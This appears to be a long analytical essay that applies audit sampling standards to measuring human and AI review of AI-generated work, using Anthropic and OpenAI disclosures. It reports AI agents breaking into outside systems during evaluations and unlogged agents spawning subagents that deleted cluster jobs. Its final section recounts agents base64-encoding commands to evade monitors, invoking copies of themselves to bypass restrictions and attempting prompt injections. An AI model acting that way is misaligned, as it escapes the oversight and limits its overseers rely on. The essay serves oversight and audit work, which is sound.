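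### A search that missed a set of transcripts

An investigation at Anthropic this summer shows how much a review can depend on how the list of items to review is built. On July 30, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

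Rep. Casar's office (2026) asked Anthropic in a follow-up letter what period, models and types of evaluation those transcripts covered, and whether the company could affirm that there were no other incidents. Answering the first question would define the population, and the second can't be answered reliably unless that population is complete.

The population was not complete. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents look for the relevant material. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and they contained a fourth incident, dating from January. A more careful scan of the original 141,000 transcripts would not have found this incident, because it was not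 among them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is much better evidence than the first scan. Searching broadly and filtering afterwards is the right order, because filtering can't recover an item that the search left out. Finding the four known incidents again is also a real but small test of the scan. The four were not a random sample of all such incidents, because they all came from evaluations that the same outside partner had built. Even if they had been, finding all four would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a scan that catches only about half of such incidents.

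The wider list still contains only transcripts that Anthropic holds, and it includes "many" non-cyber evaluations, not all. A test from outside would start from the partner's own records of the evaluations it ran, or from the access records of the systems the models reached, and check whether each run appears among the 481 million.

### Two omissions in the August risk report

The August report assesses catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models and covers events up to July 15. It describes two more cases in which a population was incomplete.

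The smaller one began when an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded commentary, Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use, and its automated monitoring did not cover it. The agent started other agents, which were also outside the monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic found out that the agents existed.

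This was an accidental version of tracing from outside evidence. Someone noticed an effect, looked for the agent run behind it, and found no record of one. This worked only because the effect was hard to miss. An unlogged agent that did its job properly would have given nobody a reason to look. The event establishes that at least one chain of agent runs was missing from the records, but it gives almost no indication of how many others were. To find out, the company could regularly sample deleted jobs from the cluster's own records and look for the person or agent behind each one.

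Anthropic thinks the deletion was accidental and that the agent meant to remove nothing but its own jobs, but the company acknowledges that it can't confirm this without a record of the run. Finding the omission did not fix it, because nobody can now review what the agent did.

Under ISA 530, items that an auditor can't test count as deviations, and paragraph A15 gives lost documentation as an example. If the agent's run had been on a list and its transcript had then gone missing, an auditor who selected the run would have had to count it as a deviation. Because the run was never on any list, an auditor could not select or count it. A company that fails to log some runs can therefore end up with a better review rate than one that logs every run and loses a few transcripts.

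The larger failure involved contractors who converse with Claude models and rate their answers. Anthropic runs classifiers, automated filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these filters did not protect any of the traffic on the contractor platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so reviewers never saw traffic that should have raised an alarm.

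Someone checking the log of flags in January 2026, for example, would have found none from the contractor platforms. They would also have found none if the classifiers had been working and the contractors had asked nothing dangerous, so a log that contains only flags isn't enough to tell whether the classifiers are working. If the classifiers had recorded every exchange they checked, including the harmless ones, a simple reconciliation would have exposed the problem within days by showing millions of exchanges and no checks.

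In this case, however, Anthropic still had transcripts of the conversations and ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over them to look for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the model's defenses. Staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

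That result is reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts, since people read only 92, and on the set of transcripts being complete. The two accounts differ slightly on completeness. The Next Web describes a review of every message people sent in the period, while ai.rud.is describes a review of retained transcripts. Unless the company kept everything, the review had its own sampling frame, which someone would also need to check.

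The two failures show why it matters which records a company keeps. Anthropic could rebuild the missing reviews from the transcripts even without flags, but it could only guess at what the agent had been doing when there was no transcript. The same applies to the rest of its internal AI use. In the passages that thezvi quotes, Anthropic says it excludes some non-coding use from its automated monitoring but logs most of what it excludes. A company can still check logged work that nobody has reviewed, and it can include that work in the total when it reports how much was reviewed.

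### What the February report covered

Anthropic published its previous risk report in February 2026, while the contractor platforms were still running without the classifiers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes itself as an assessment of "Anthropic's activities as a whole", including models that the company runs only internally. It does not exclude the platforms from its scope, and on any natural reading the company's activities include 133 million conversations with contractors.

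But the August report says, in a passage quoted by The Next Web, that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". So the stated population included the contractor traffic, but the analysis left it out. Readers could not have discovered this from the text of the February report, because a broad statement of scope looks the same whether or not the underlying list is complete.

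The omission also undermines a specific claim in the February report, which lists manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers among the protections against misuse of Anthropic's more capable models. The contractors were in effect exempt, but outside vendors vetted them, many without screening that would have stopped even the less sophisticated kind of attacker. The claim was presumably true of the exempt users Anthropic had on record.

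Anthropic has since raised its February assessment of this risk from "very low" to "low". It also concluded, rightly, that the discovery makes other, similar problems more likely. Under paragraph A17 of ISA 530, when deviations share a feature, the auditor may identify every item in the population with that feature and extend the testing to all of them. Here the shared feature is the setting, so the natural next step would be to list every source of traffic with that setting.

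### Monitoring since August

At the time of the August report, Anthropic's automated monitoring still did not cover all employees or all AI use on its most sensitive clusters. On August 31, the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended offline monitoring, meaning automated checks of transcripts after the fact, to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

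This is an improvement, but the wording makes coverage hard to quantify. "Most" leaves out an unknown share, and "frontier" and "agentic" each exclude some AI use from the total that "most" refers to. Anthropic did not publish the share of agent runs now covered or a list of what remains outside. Without either, outsiders can't tell whether the run that deleted the jobs would be in the sampling frame today.

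The company was more open about the gap behind the summer's break-ins. Its earlier monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally only checked a sample of transcripts afterwards.

In the longer term, Anthropic aims for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, with central logs of all critical AI development activities and AI that searches them for problems. It planned to reach this state before AI doubles the pace of its research. That would give it a far better sampling frame than it has had so far. Someone would still have to decide which activities are critical and check the central log against a record that doesn't feed into it.

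### Records that could test a list of AI work

Such a record is most useful if people keep it for reasons unrelated to oversight. In the contractor case, one setting controlled both the safeguard and the evidence that it was working. The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends separating the two, for example by having an independent service issue a receipt for each task before it starts, so someone can later match the receipts to the logs. Most companies don't have such a service, but they do have bills, machine records and code histories, each of which could serve as a partial check.

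| Record | What it could test | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inference billing: charges for running AI models | Whether the logged runs account for all the usage the company paid for | Use that nobody bills, such as a developer's use of its own models; what each run was for |
| Compute use: time on the company's processors | Whether jobs ran that match no logged agent | Work on an outside provider's machines; small runs among much larger jobs |
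| Access logs: who or what connected to a system | Whether each recorded action has an agent run or a person behind it | Work that touches no logged system; the difference between an employee and an agent using that employee's account |
| Repository history: changes to the code | Whether every merged change is in the review log | Actions on live systems, discarded drafts and research results; AI-written code with no trace of AI |

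Billing records are probably the best first check for most companies, because the provider has its own reasons to count carefully. Providers usually charge by the token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word. Suppose a company's bill for a month covers 50 billion tokens, but the agent runs in its log add up to 41 billion. The missing 18% may be harmless, for instance if employees also use a chat assistant on the same account, but someone has to show that. The share of runs missing from the log may also be far from 18%, since one long run can use as many tokens as a thousand short ones.

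An AI developer may not bill itself, but its servers still have to process every request, so a count taken there would serve the same purpose. The count would have to come from a part of the system that the logging and monitoring settings don't control. Otherwise it could fail at the same time as the log it is supposed to test.

Access logs come closest to what is needed to check the claim about agents, because they record actions as well as volume. Anthropic might have used them to find the unlogged agents before the jobs disappeared, if the cluster recorded agents separately from the employees who started them. Repository history is suitable for checking the claim about production, if the company can also match merged changes to what went live. This doesn't establish whether any of these records is as dependable as the financial records auditors use.

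None of the four helps much with the research claim. A manager may read an AI-produced result in a chat window and drop a project because of it. The bill would include the tokens and the access log might include the session, but neither would show that the result led to the decision.

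## Choosing the sampling unit

A bill counts tokens, an access log counts actions, and a repository's history counts changes. Even with a complete list, an organization has to decide what counts as one item before it can report the share that people reviewed.

ISA 530 calls the individual items in a population sampling units and leaves the choice of unit to the auditor. Paragraph A2 of the IAASA edition gives as examples checks on a deposit slip, credit entries on a bank statement, sales invoices, customers' balances, and monetary units, which are single dollars or euros. The same account can often be divided in several of these ways. If customers owe a company $500,000, the auditor could treat the debt as 40 balances, 900 unpaid invoices or 500,000 single dollars. Checking half of the balances might cover a tenth of the money or nearly all of it, depending on their size.

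The AICPA guide bases the choice of sampling unit on the rule being tested. In its example, a company pays its bills with vouchers, and one voucher can cover several invoices. If the rule requires a signature on each voucher, the unit is the voucher. If someone has to approve each invoice, the unit is the voucher's line for that invoice, because a signed voucher could include an invoice that nobody approved. Similarly, if an engineer must approve every pull request, the unit is the pull request. If a person must approve every command an agent runs, the unit is the command, and sampling pull requests wouldn't test the rule.

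When more than one unit would suit the purpose, the amount of work each requires also matters. An auditor who chooses the line as the unit, rather than the invoice, can test a selected line without testing every other line on the invoice.

### Sampling by the dollar

In monetary unit sampling, the sampling unit is the individual dollar. An auditor can't audit a dollar on its own, so the auditor selects individual dollars and then examines the whole item that contains each one. The AICPA guide compares the selected dollar to a hook that snags the item around it.

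Suppose five invoices total $15,000 and the auditor wants three selections. Dividing the total by three gives an interval of $5,000. The auditor picks a random starting point between 1 and 5,000, say 2,000, and adds up the invoices in order. The auditor selects the invoices containing the 2,000th, 7,000th and 12,000th dollars.

| Invoice | Amount | Running total | Selected dollars | Chance of selection |
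|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,200 | $1,200 | None | 24% |
| B | $300 | $1,500 | None | 6% |
| C | $6,500 | $8,000 | 2,000th and 7,000th | 100% |
| D | $2,500 | $10,500 | None | 50% |
| E | $4,500 | $15,000 | 12,000th | 90% |

Every dollar has the same chance of selection, so an invoice's chance grows with its size. Invoice C is larger than the interval, so it is selected from any starting point. Here it is selected twice, but the auditor examines it only once. An invoice for zero dollars can never be selected, so an auditor who cares about such items has to test them separately.

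According to Appendix 1 of ISA 530, this method directs effort to the larger items and can reduce the sample size. Suppose an auditor will tolerate $15,000 of overstatement in a $500,000 balance and accepts a 5% risk of missing more than that. Under the AICPA guide, the auditor divides the $15,000 by a factor of 3, which gives an interval of $5,000 and therefore 100 selections. If exactly $15,000 of the balance (3%) were fictitious, 100 randomly chosen dollars would include none of the fictitious ones about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048).

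Kenneth Stringer developed the method at the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, which adopted it in 1962 (Tucker, 1994, *Initial Efforts of Kenneth W. Stringer to Develop a Statistical Sampling Plan*). He worked on it with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University and presented it to statisticians in 1963. Van Heerden had already published a similar procedure in a Dutch accounting journal (1961, *Steekproeven als middel van accountantscontrole*), but American accountants were slow to hear of it.

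Stringer was trying to handle samples that contain no errors, which are common in auditing. The usual formulas estimate the margin of error from the variation among the errors in the sample, so they don't work when there are none. The National Academies report *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* summarizes 55 audits of receivables in which the median error rate was 2.4% of items. At that rate, a sample of 100 items would contain only two or three errors on average.

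In the same audits, the median error rate was 4.0% when researchers counted dollars instead of items, because larger items were more likely to be wrong. The researchers used audits with unusually many errors, so neither figure is typical, but they differ only because of the unit counted.

### One set of pull requests, two coverage figures

The same thing can happen with review coverage, on a much larger scale. Suppose a team merges 1,000 AI-written pull requests in a quarter, and reviewers read all of the small ones but only 20 of the large ones.

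| | Pull requests | Lines | Pull requests reviewed | Lines reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (20 lines each) | 900 | 18,000 | 900 | 18,000 |
| Large (820 lines each) | 100 | 82,000 | 20 | 16,400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100,000 | 920 (92%) | 34,400 (34.4%) |

Both percentages are correct, but they answer different questions. The 92% measures how often people follow a rule that every pull request needs a reviewer, and the 34.4% measures how much of the new code a person has read. Auditors normally test a control the first way, counting each deviation the same whatever the size of the transaction. The AICPA guide also allows for the second kind of question, saying in a footnote that auditors can use dollar sampling on a control to learn how much money passed through transactions with deviations.

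A random sample of 100 pull requests would contain about 90 small ones and 10 large ones, and reviewers would have read about 92 of them. The team could instead sample by line, picking a random start and selecting every 1,000th line, as an auditor selects dollars. About 82 of the 100 selections would fall in large pull requests and 18 in small ones. Reviewers would have read about 34 of the 100 pull requests that contain the selected lines. This figure estimates the share of lines reviewed, so reporting it as the share of pull requests would be a mistake.

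Sampling by line is a good way to find large unread changes, but it can take much more work than sampling by pull request. If the tester only has to look up whether a review took place, the two methods take about the same amount of work. If the tester has to read each selected pull request in full, the sample by pull request requires reading about 10,000 lines and the sample by line about 67,600.

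The team should choose the sampling unit before it looks at any results. Suppose it will accept a deviation rate of 10%, and finds that 8% of pull requests but 65.6% of lines are unreviewed. It passes if the unit is the pull request and fails if the unit is the line. A team that computes both figures before choosing a unit can hardly fail the test. Any sampling risk it reports will also be wrong, because it calculated the risk for one test but gave itself two chances to pass.

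Even when the unit is fixed, people can change how much goes into it. If authors start splitting each small pull request into two of 10 lines, the team will have 1,900 pull requests and reviewers will have read 1,820 of them. Coverage rises from 92% to 96% although nobody has read an extra line. A team that reports coverage by pull request should probably also publish the typical size of its pull requests.

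### Candidate units for AI work

The table lists five possible units, roughly from small to large. The order isn't strict, since one agent run can produce several pull requests and one pull request can take several runs.

| Unit | What a reviewer can judge | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call: one action by an agent, such as running a command | Whether the action was permitted and looks safe | The reason for the action, and its effect in combination with others |
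| Completion: a model's response to one request | Whether the response is accurate and does what the request asked | Earlier requests, and what people or agents did with the response |
| Trajectory: the full record of one agent run | How the agent reached its result, including failed attempts and shortcuts | Related runs by other agents, and whether anyone used the result |
| Pull request | Whether the change works and fits the codebase | Actions on live systems, discarded attempts, and problems that arise only when several changes combine |
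| Contribution: a piece of research or engineering with one purpose | Whether the work achieves its purpose and the people responsible understand it | Line-by-line detail, and an easy way to count |

**Tool calls** are easy to count and are sometimes all an AI provider can see. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. Anthropic used single calls because it had no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into sessions, and it acknowledges that it therefore couldn't see how actions combined. An agent might read a file of passwords, compress a folder and upload the result to a website. Each call could be normal work, so a reviewer who saw only one would have little reason to object.

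In that study, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. This is a share of calls, not of agents or tasks, so agents that make many calls count for more. It also hides a difference by task complexity, since 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These percentages don't measure review coverage, because they include human involvement much weaker than review.

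**Completions** suit work that ends with a single answer, such as a summary or a translation. They are a poor unit for agents, because a long run contains many completions and most make little sense without the ones before them.

Trajectories are the natural unit for a claim about what agents do, but they vary greatly in length. Anthropic measured turns in its coding tool, Claude Code, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it next stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026, one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. A session can contain many turns, so whole trajectories can differ even more, yet each counts as one unit in the sample.

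People also switch units without noticing. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said that it used an automated system to monitor tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to staff for review. The first figure is a number of trajectories and the second is a number of conversations, so dividing one by the other gives a rate only if each conversation is exactly one trajectory.

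**Pull requests** are the most convenient unit for a claim about production code because they have clear boundaries, a date and usually a recorded decision. Bodkin and colleagues used them for their open-source review rates, calling them an "accessible abstraction" because most contributions consist of several. Their figures suggest that AI-written pull requests tend to be larger than others. In the second quarter of 2026, 16.8% of the average project's submitted pull requests had traces of AI, but those accounted for 22.5% of its submitted lines (both averages give more weight to projects with more core contributors). If reviewers tend to skip large pull requests, a review rate counted by pull request could therefore overstate how much AI-written code people read.

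Bodkin and colleagues propose the **contribution** as the unit for their own audits. They define it as a substantial piece of research or development that someone is accountable for and that changes what the organization makes or believes. Examples are a finished experiment with its conclusions, a new dataset, or a change to how the company trains its models. The definition depends on purpose and effect, not size, so one contribution may span hundreds of commits (saved sets of code changes) or hundreds of simultaneous agent runs.

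One of their fictional cases shows why someone might want such a large unit. A team builds a system that tries many ways of training a model, scores the results, and automatically passes the best version to other teams. AI agents write about 70% of the code. An auditor asks what happens when a training run stops early, and the team lead answers that the system leaves the run out of the ranking. In fact, the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run can rank first. Nobody on the team knows whether this has ever happened. Human review coverage is 100% when measured by pull request, but the team still doesn't understand a central part of what it built.

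The case is invented, so it shows only that such a failure is possible. The contribution also has a serious drawback as a sampling unit, because no system produces a list of contributions. Someone has to decide where each one begins and ends, and two auditors could reasonably disagree. If two projects rely on the same data-loading code, that code belongs to both and has two chances of selection. For research claims, using the contribution is probably worth the trouble, since a decision rests on a whole result and not on one of its pull requests. An organization that uses this unit should list its contributions before anyone selects a sample.

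### Reading only part of a trajectory

Applying the AICPA's rule for invoices, a reviewer who makes the trajectory the sampling unit has to test all of each selected trajectory, however the organization defines reading one. Because a trajectory may have thousands of steps, a reviewer may want to select some trajectories and read only a few steps of each. Statisticians call this two-stage sampling, and it is a legitimate method, but it doesn't test whole trajectories.

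Reading a few steps from each trajectory can catch far fewer problems than reading whole trajectories. Suppose every trajectory has 200 steps, and one in ten contains a single harmful step. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly selected trajectories in full should find about 10 harmful steps. A reviewer who reads 10 random steps from each has a 5% chance of catching the harmful step in a trajectory that contains one, and will find no harmful steps about 61% of the time. That reviewer could then truthfully report "We sampled 100 trajectories and found no problems", even though 10% of trajectories in the population have a problem.

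The 1,000 steps are also not 1,000 separate pieces of evidence, because steps in the same trajectory tend to resemble each other. Appendix 4 of ISA 530 warns against selecting blocks of neighboring items for a similar reason. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of steps by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of steps read per trajectory and *r* is the correlation between steps in the same trajectory. With 10 steps per trajectory and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 1,000 steps are worth about 180 independent ones.

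When trajectories differ in length, selecting them with equal probability gives their steps unequal chances of being read. If the reviewer reads 10 steps from each selected trajectory, a step in a 20-step trajectory is 100 times as likely to be read as a step in a 2,000-step trajectory. The reviewer can give every step the same chance by selecting trajectories in proportion to their number of steps, as an auditor selects invoices in proportion to their dollar value.

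### Size and risk

Sampling by line or token gives more attention to large pieces of work, which aren't necessarily the dangerous ones. In accounting, size is a fairly good guide to possible harm. Dollar sampling generally assumes that an invoice recorded at $300 can't be overstated by more than $300, so a small invoice can overstate the total only slightly. The harm from a line of code has no such limit. A single setting left Anthropic's contractor platforms without their bioweapon filters for about a year, and changing a setting may take only one line. A team that selects every 1,000th line has a 0.1% chance of selecting any given one-line change.

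Many of the lines counted may be harmless. Bodkin and colleagues include automatically generated files and code copied from other projects in their line counts, up to 20,000 lines per pull request. At one selection per 1,000 lines, a single 20,000-line pull request would use up 20 selections. A change that only replaces an image or alters who may run a file has no lines to count, so it would never be selected, just as an invoice for zero dollars is never selected when auditors sample by dollar.

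Lines are also an unreliable measure of how much work people and AI have done. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. The two figures use different baselines, and the second is the staff's own guess, but a lower figure for output is what one would expect if AI makes it easy to write more lines.

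Token counts don't track risk either. An agent can use many tokens rerunning a failing test and few sending a customer an email that nobody can take back. In the study of tool calls, Anthropic found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. It therefore had Claude rate the risk of the calls from 1 to 10, separately from their volume. Groups of calls that deployed bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, and groups that sent meeting reminders averaged 1.7.

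An organization could select work in proportion to scores like these, but a score is a model's estimate, and the sample would probably miss a dangerous change that the model scored too low. It seems safer to examine every change to a short list of critical systems, such as access controls and monitoring, and to sample the rest. Financial auditors already do this under the AICPA guide. They examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, and exclude those items from the population they sample.

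## Deciding what counts as a reviewed item

After selecting a pull request, a tester has to decide whether anyone reviewed it, which is not always obvious. The record might show an approval that came eight seconds after submission, or one from another AI. If a team settles such cases only after seeing how many there are, it can pick whichever answer gives the better figure.

Auditors define a deviation before they test anything, so that they count "all, and only" the relevant conditions (ISA 530, IAASA edition, paragraph A6). For example, a customer may mail a payment just before the date on which the auditor asks customers to confirm what they owe, and the company may receive it a few days later. The company's books show a debt that the customer considers paid, but nobody has made an error, so the auditor doesn't count the difference as a misstatement.

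Review records have similar delays. If an engineer approves a change at 11:50 p.m., the change merges at midnight, and the approval is copied to the log at 12:15 a.m., the review looks late in the log. The word "only" excludes that change from the deviations, because the approval came before the merge. The word "all" includes a change that an engineer approved for themselves under a rule that requires a second person, even though the log contains an approval.

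A usable definition of a reviewed item has to specify who reviews, what they read, by when, and what record they leave. For example, a team might require that before any AI-written change merges, someone other than the person who started the agent read the whole change and record a decision. A deviation is then any merged change for which part of this requirement wasn't met, or for which nobody can show that it was.

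### Items that are hard to test

ISA 530 distinguishes an item that the test doesn't apply to from an item whose evidence is missing. Under paragraph 10, the auditor replaces a properly voided check with another item, because nobody had to authorize a payment that the company never made. Under paragraph 11, a payment whose authorization form the company has lost counts as a deviation. In paragraph .40 of AS 2315, the PCAOB adds that the auditor should consider why the test was impossible.

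The treatment of changes with missing records can affect the result considerably. Suppose a tester selects 100 changes and finds proof of review for 85, proof that nobody reviewed 5, and no usable records for the other 10. Counting those 10 as deviations gives a coverage of 85%. Dropping them gives about 94%, and replacing them with 10 changes that do have records would probably give a similar figure. Counting them as deviations may be unfair to engineers who did their job, but if they are dropped or replaced, a team could raise its measured coverage by losing records.

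Before counting a deviation, the auditor can look for other evidence. Paragraph A16 of ISA 530 gives the example of a customer who doesn't answer a request to confirm a debt. The auditor can instead look for the customer's later payment, with evidence of where the money came from and which items it was meant to settle. For a code review, the tester might find the reviewer's dated comments in a chat channel, or a later version of the change that fixes the problems the reviewer raised. A message saying "looks good" wouldn't be enough unless it was clear which change it referred to.

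The PCAOB also allows a shortcut in paragraph .25, which covers tests of details but seems just as sensible here. If counting every untestable item as wrong wouldn't change the conclusion, the auditor needn't pursue those items. The auditor should still consider whether the reason for the missing evidence reflects on the integrity of managers or employees. For example, ten records missing from one engineer's work are more worrying than ten lost in a server failure.

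Some reviews work only in combination with another control. Under paragraph .36, if it takes two or more controls together to affect a risk, the auditor treats them as a single procedure. Suppose an AI tool marks the risky lines in each change and an engineer then checks them. In a sample of 100 changes, the tool failed to run on 6, and the engineer ignored the marked lines on 7 others. Tested separately, the two steps have deviation rates of 6% and 7%, both within a tolerable rate of 10%, but the combined procedure has a deviation rate of 13%, which exceeds it.

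Under paragraph .35, a missing approval doesn't prove an error. If a team merges 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain a serious bug, and leaves 100 unreviewed, about 5 of the unreviewed changes will have a serious bug, assuming the bugs are spread evenly. The team therefore shouldn't describe its 100 deviations as 100 faults. An unreviewed change still counts as a deviation, even if the team later shows that the code was fine.

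### Five doubtful reviews

The team's rule, that a person reads the whole change and records a decision before it merges, can be tried on some awkward cases.

An engineer approves a 400-line change eight seconds after an agent submits it. Nobody reads 50 lines a second, so the approval alone doesn't show that the engineer read the change. But the engineer may have watched the agent write it, or read a nearly identical version an hour earlier. The tester should look for evidence of this and count a deviation if there is none. A one-line change doesn't need this check. It would be sensible to set a maximum reading speed in advance and require supporting evidence for any faster approval. Slow approvals are harder to judge, because a pull request can sit open for two days before someone approves it without reading it.

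If another AI gives the only approval, the change is a deviation because the rule requires a person, however good the AI reviewer is. A team that is happy with AI review can change its rule, but it can't then report the result as human review. The tester should also check who was using the account that approved the change, because an agent working through an engineer's account would leave an approval in the engineer's name.

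Auditing has a close parallel to the reviewer who read only a summary. Companies often rely on a manager to look over a set of figures and question anything odd. According to CAQ's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013), an alert from the Center for Audit Quality to its member audit firms, judging such a review involves understanding what information the manager used and whether the manager had the competence and authority to do the job. The level of aggregation also matters, because a manager who looks only at total sales can miss two errors that cancel out. Similarly, an engineer who reads only the summary "tidies up the login code and updates its tests" can miss a deleted permission check. If the AI that wrote the change also wrote the summary, the summary may well omit whatever the AI overlooked. Under the team's rule, a change is a deviation if the engineer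 reviewed only its summary.

If the team reverts, or undoes, a change before anyone reviews it, whether the tester should replace it in the sample depends on when the review was due. This team requires review before merging, so a change that merged unreviewed on Monday broke the rule even if the team undid it on Tuesday. If the rule had allowed a week for review after merging, the review wouldn't yet have been due, and the tester could select another change after confirming that the team had undone the whole of the first one. Similarly, an auditor has to be satisfied that the company properly voided a check before replacing it in a sample. The date of the reversal also matters, because a team that learned which changes were in the sample could revert the unreviewed ones and resubmit them later.

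If an engineer remembers reviewing a change but has no record of it, the change counts as a deviation unless something written supports that memory. This follows the reasoning of the PCAOB's rules for auditors' own work, though those rules don't bind software teams. Paragraph .06 of *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on December 15, 2026, requires an auditor's files to show clearly who did the work, who reviewed it and when. If it emerges after the files are closed that a step may not have happened, paragraph .09 requires persuasive other evidence that it did. An oral explanation can clarify written evidence but isn't enough by itself.

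The table shows how much these decisions could matter in an invented sample of 100 merged changes.

| What the tester finds | Changes | Lenient treatment | Team's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person read the whole change and recorded approval | 78 | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| A person approved within seconds, with no other sign of reading | 6 | Reviewed | Deviation |
| Only another AI approved | 5 | Reviewed | Deviation |
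| A person approved after reading a summary | 4 | Reviewed | Deviation |
| The team merged the change, then reverted it before review | 3 | Left out | Deviation |
| An engineer remembers a review but has no record | 2 | Reviewed | Deviation |
| Nobody reviewed the change | 2 | Deviation | Deviation |
| **Review coverage** | | **98% (95 of 97)** | **78% (78 of 100)** |

With a tolerable deviation rate of 10%, the team passes easily in one column and fails by a wide margin in the other. The figure can rise from 78% to 98% without anyone falsifying a record.

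### Whether the review worked

Even the 78% is only evidence that reviews took place. According to the CAQ, verifying a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" that a review control is effective. The resulting risk is a non-sampling risk, so checking every approval in the log instead of a sample would not reduce it.

How carefully reviewers read can easily matter more than coverage. Suppose a team has 1,000 changes with 50 serious bugs spread evenly among them, and its reviewers read 900 of the changes. If they notice 60% of the bugs in what they read, they find 27 of the 50. Reading all 1,000 changes with the same care would raise that to 30, while reading the same 900 with enough care to notice 80% of the bugs would raise it to 36. If the team reports only coverage, its figures will show the first improvement but not the second.

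To test whether a review control works, auditors typically examine what the reviewer did to identify and investigate problems, and what they concluded. CAQ adds that asking management alone is not enough. In a code review, the nearest evidence is the reviewer's questions, requested changes, and the author's responses. This evidence is weak when a reviewer says nothing, since a good change may need no comment. But if a reviewer approves 200 changes in a row without a question, someone should look more closely. The fall in comments per thousand lines that Bodkin and colleagues found is worrying for the same reason.

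A stronger test is to have a second engineer reread some approved changes to see what the original reviewer missed. The tester can use the same sample to check that the reviews took place. The PCAOB allows dual-purpose samples in paragraph .44, provided that the sample is large enough for both tests and the auditor evaluates deviations and misstatements separately. The team would then report two results, for example that people reviewed 78 of 100 changes and that a second reader found serious bugs in 3 of those 78.

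As CAQ summarizes the PCAOB's rule, an auditor of internal control has to test a control directly and can't infer that it works merely because other tests detected no misstatements. Concluding that human review works because nothing has gone wrong relies on the same kind of inference.

### OpenAI's 99.9%

In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning model behavior that conflicts with what developers or users intend. The monitor was a model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had access to all of the agent's inputs and outputs, including its tool calls and written reasoning. OpenAI sent more severe cases to people within 30 minutes.

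The system sent very little of this traffic to people. IT Brief UK reported "tens of millions" of trajectories, and about 1,000 conversations went to staff after moderate-severity alerts. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million and each conversation is one trajectory, these alerts sent staff at most about one trajectory in 20,000.

Statisticians call a yes-or-no property of an item an attribute. "Monitored by a model" and "reviewed by a person" are two attributes of the same trajectories, and the first is about 20,000 times as common as the second. If OpenAI's rule is that people review every moderate-severity alert, the population is the 1,000 alerts, and coverage may well be 100%. A reader told only that OpenAI "reviews" its agents' work could reasonably take this to mean the percentage of trajectories monitored by a model, the percentage reviewed by a person, or the percentage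 of alerts reviewed by a person. All three figures could be correct at once.

The 0.005% doesn't measure OpenAI's human review coverage, though. Engineers presumably read much of what their own agents produce, and colleagues may review the resulting pull requests, but the published monitoring figures don't include any of that. The monitor also covers the thousands of steps behind the finished code, which most human reviewers usually don't see.

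OpenAI reported that the monitor caught agents writing commands in base64, an encoding that disguises text, to get around monitors. Agents had also called other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet, and tried to manipulate users with prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text to make an AI obey them. In one of these cases, an automated loop had repeatedly asked a model for the time until it began replying with destructive commands. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. Someone still has to decide what such a transcript means after a monitor flags it.

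OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged everything its employees had independently reported, along with problems they hadn't. This is some evidence that the monitor works, but employees report only what they notice, and both they and the monitor would miss a well-hidden problem. The company had found no real cases of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but by the auditors' rule, this doesn't establish that the monitor would catch them.

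Part of the worry is that the monitor came from the same company as the model it checked, and might not report a model like itself. An OpenAI researcher agreed that collusion was a concern and said the company checks each trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models. The researcher also expected monitors to notice an agent planning to evade them, because the models seemed unable to control what their written reasoning revealed. That defense works only while the reasoning stays readable. Testing the monitor against deliberate attacks was still a priority for future work.

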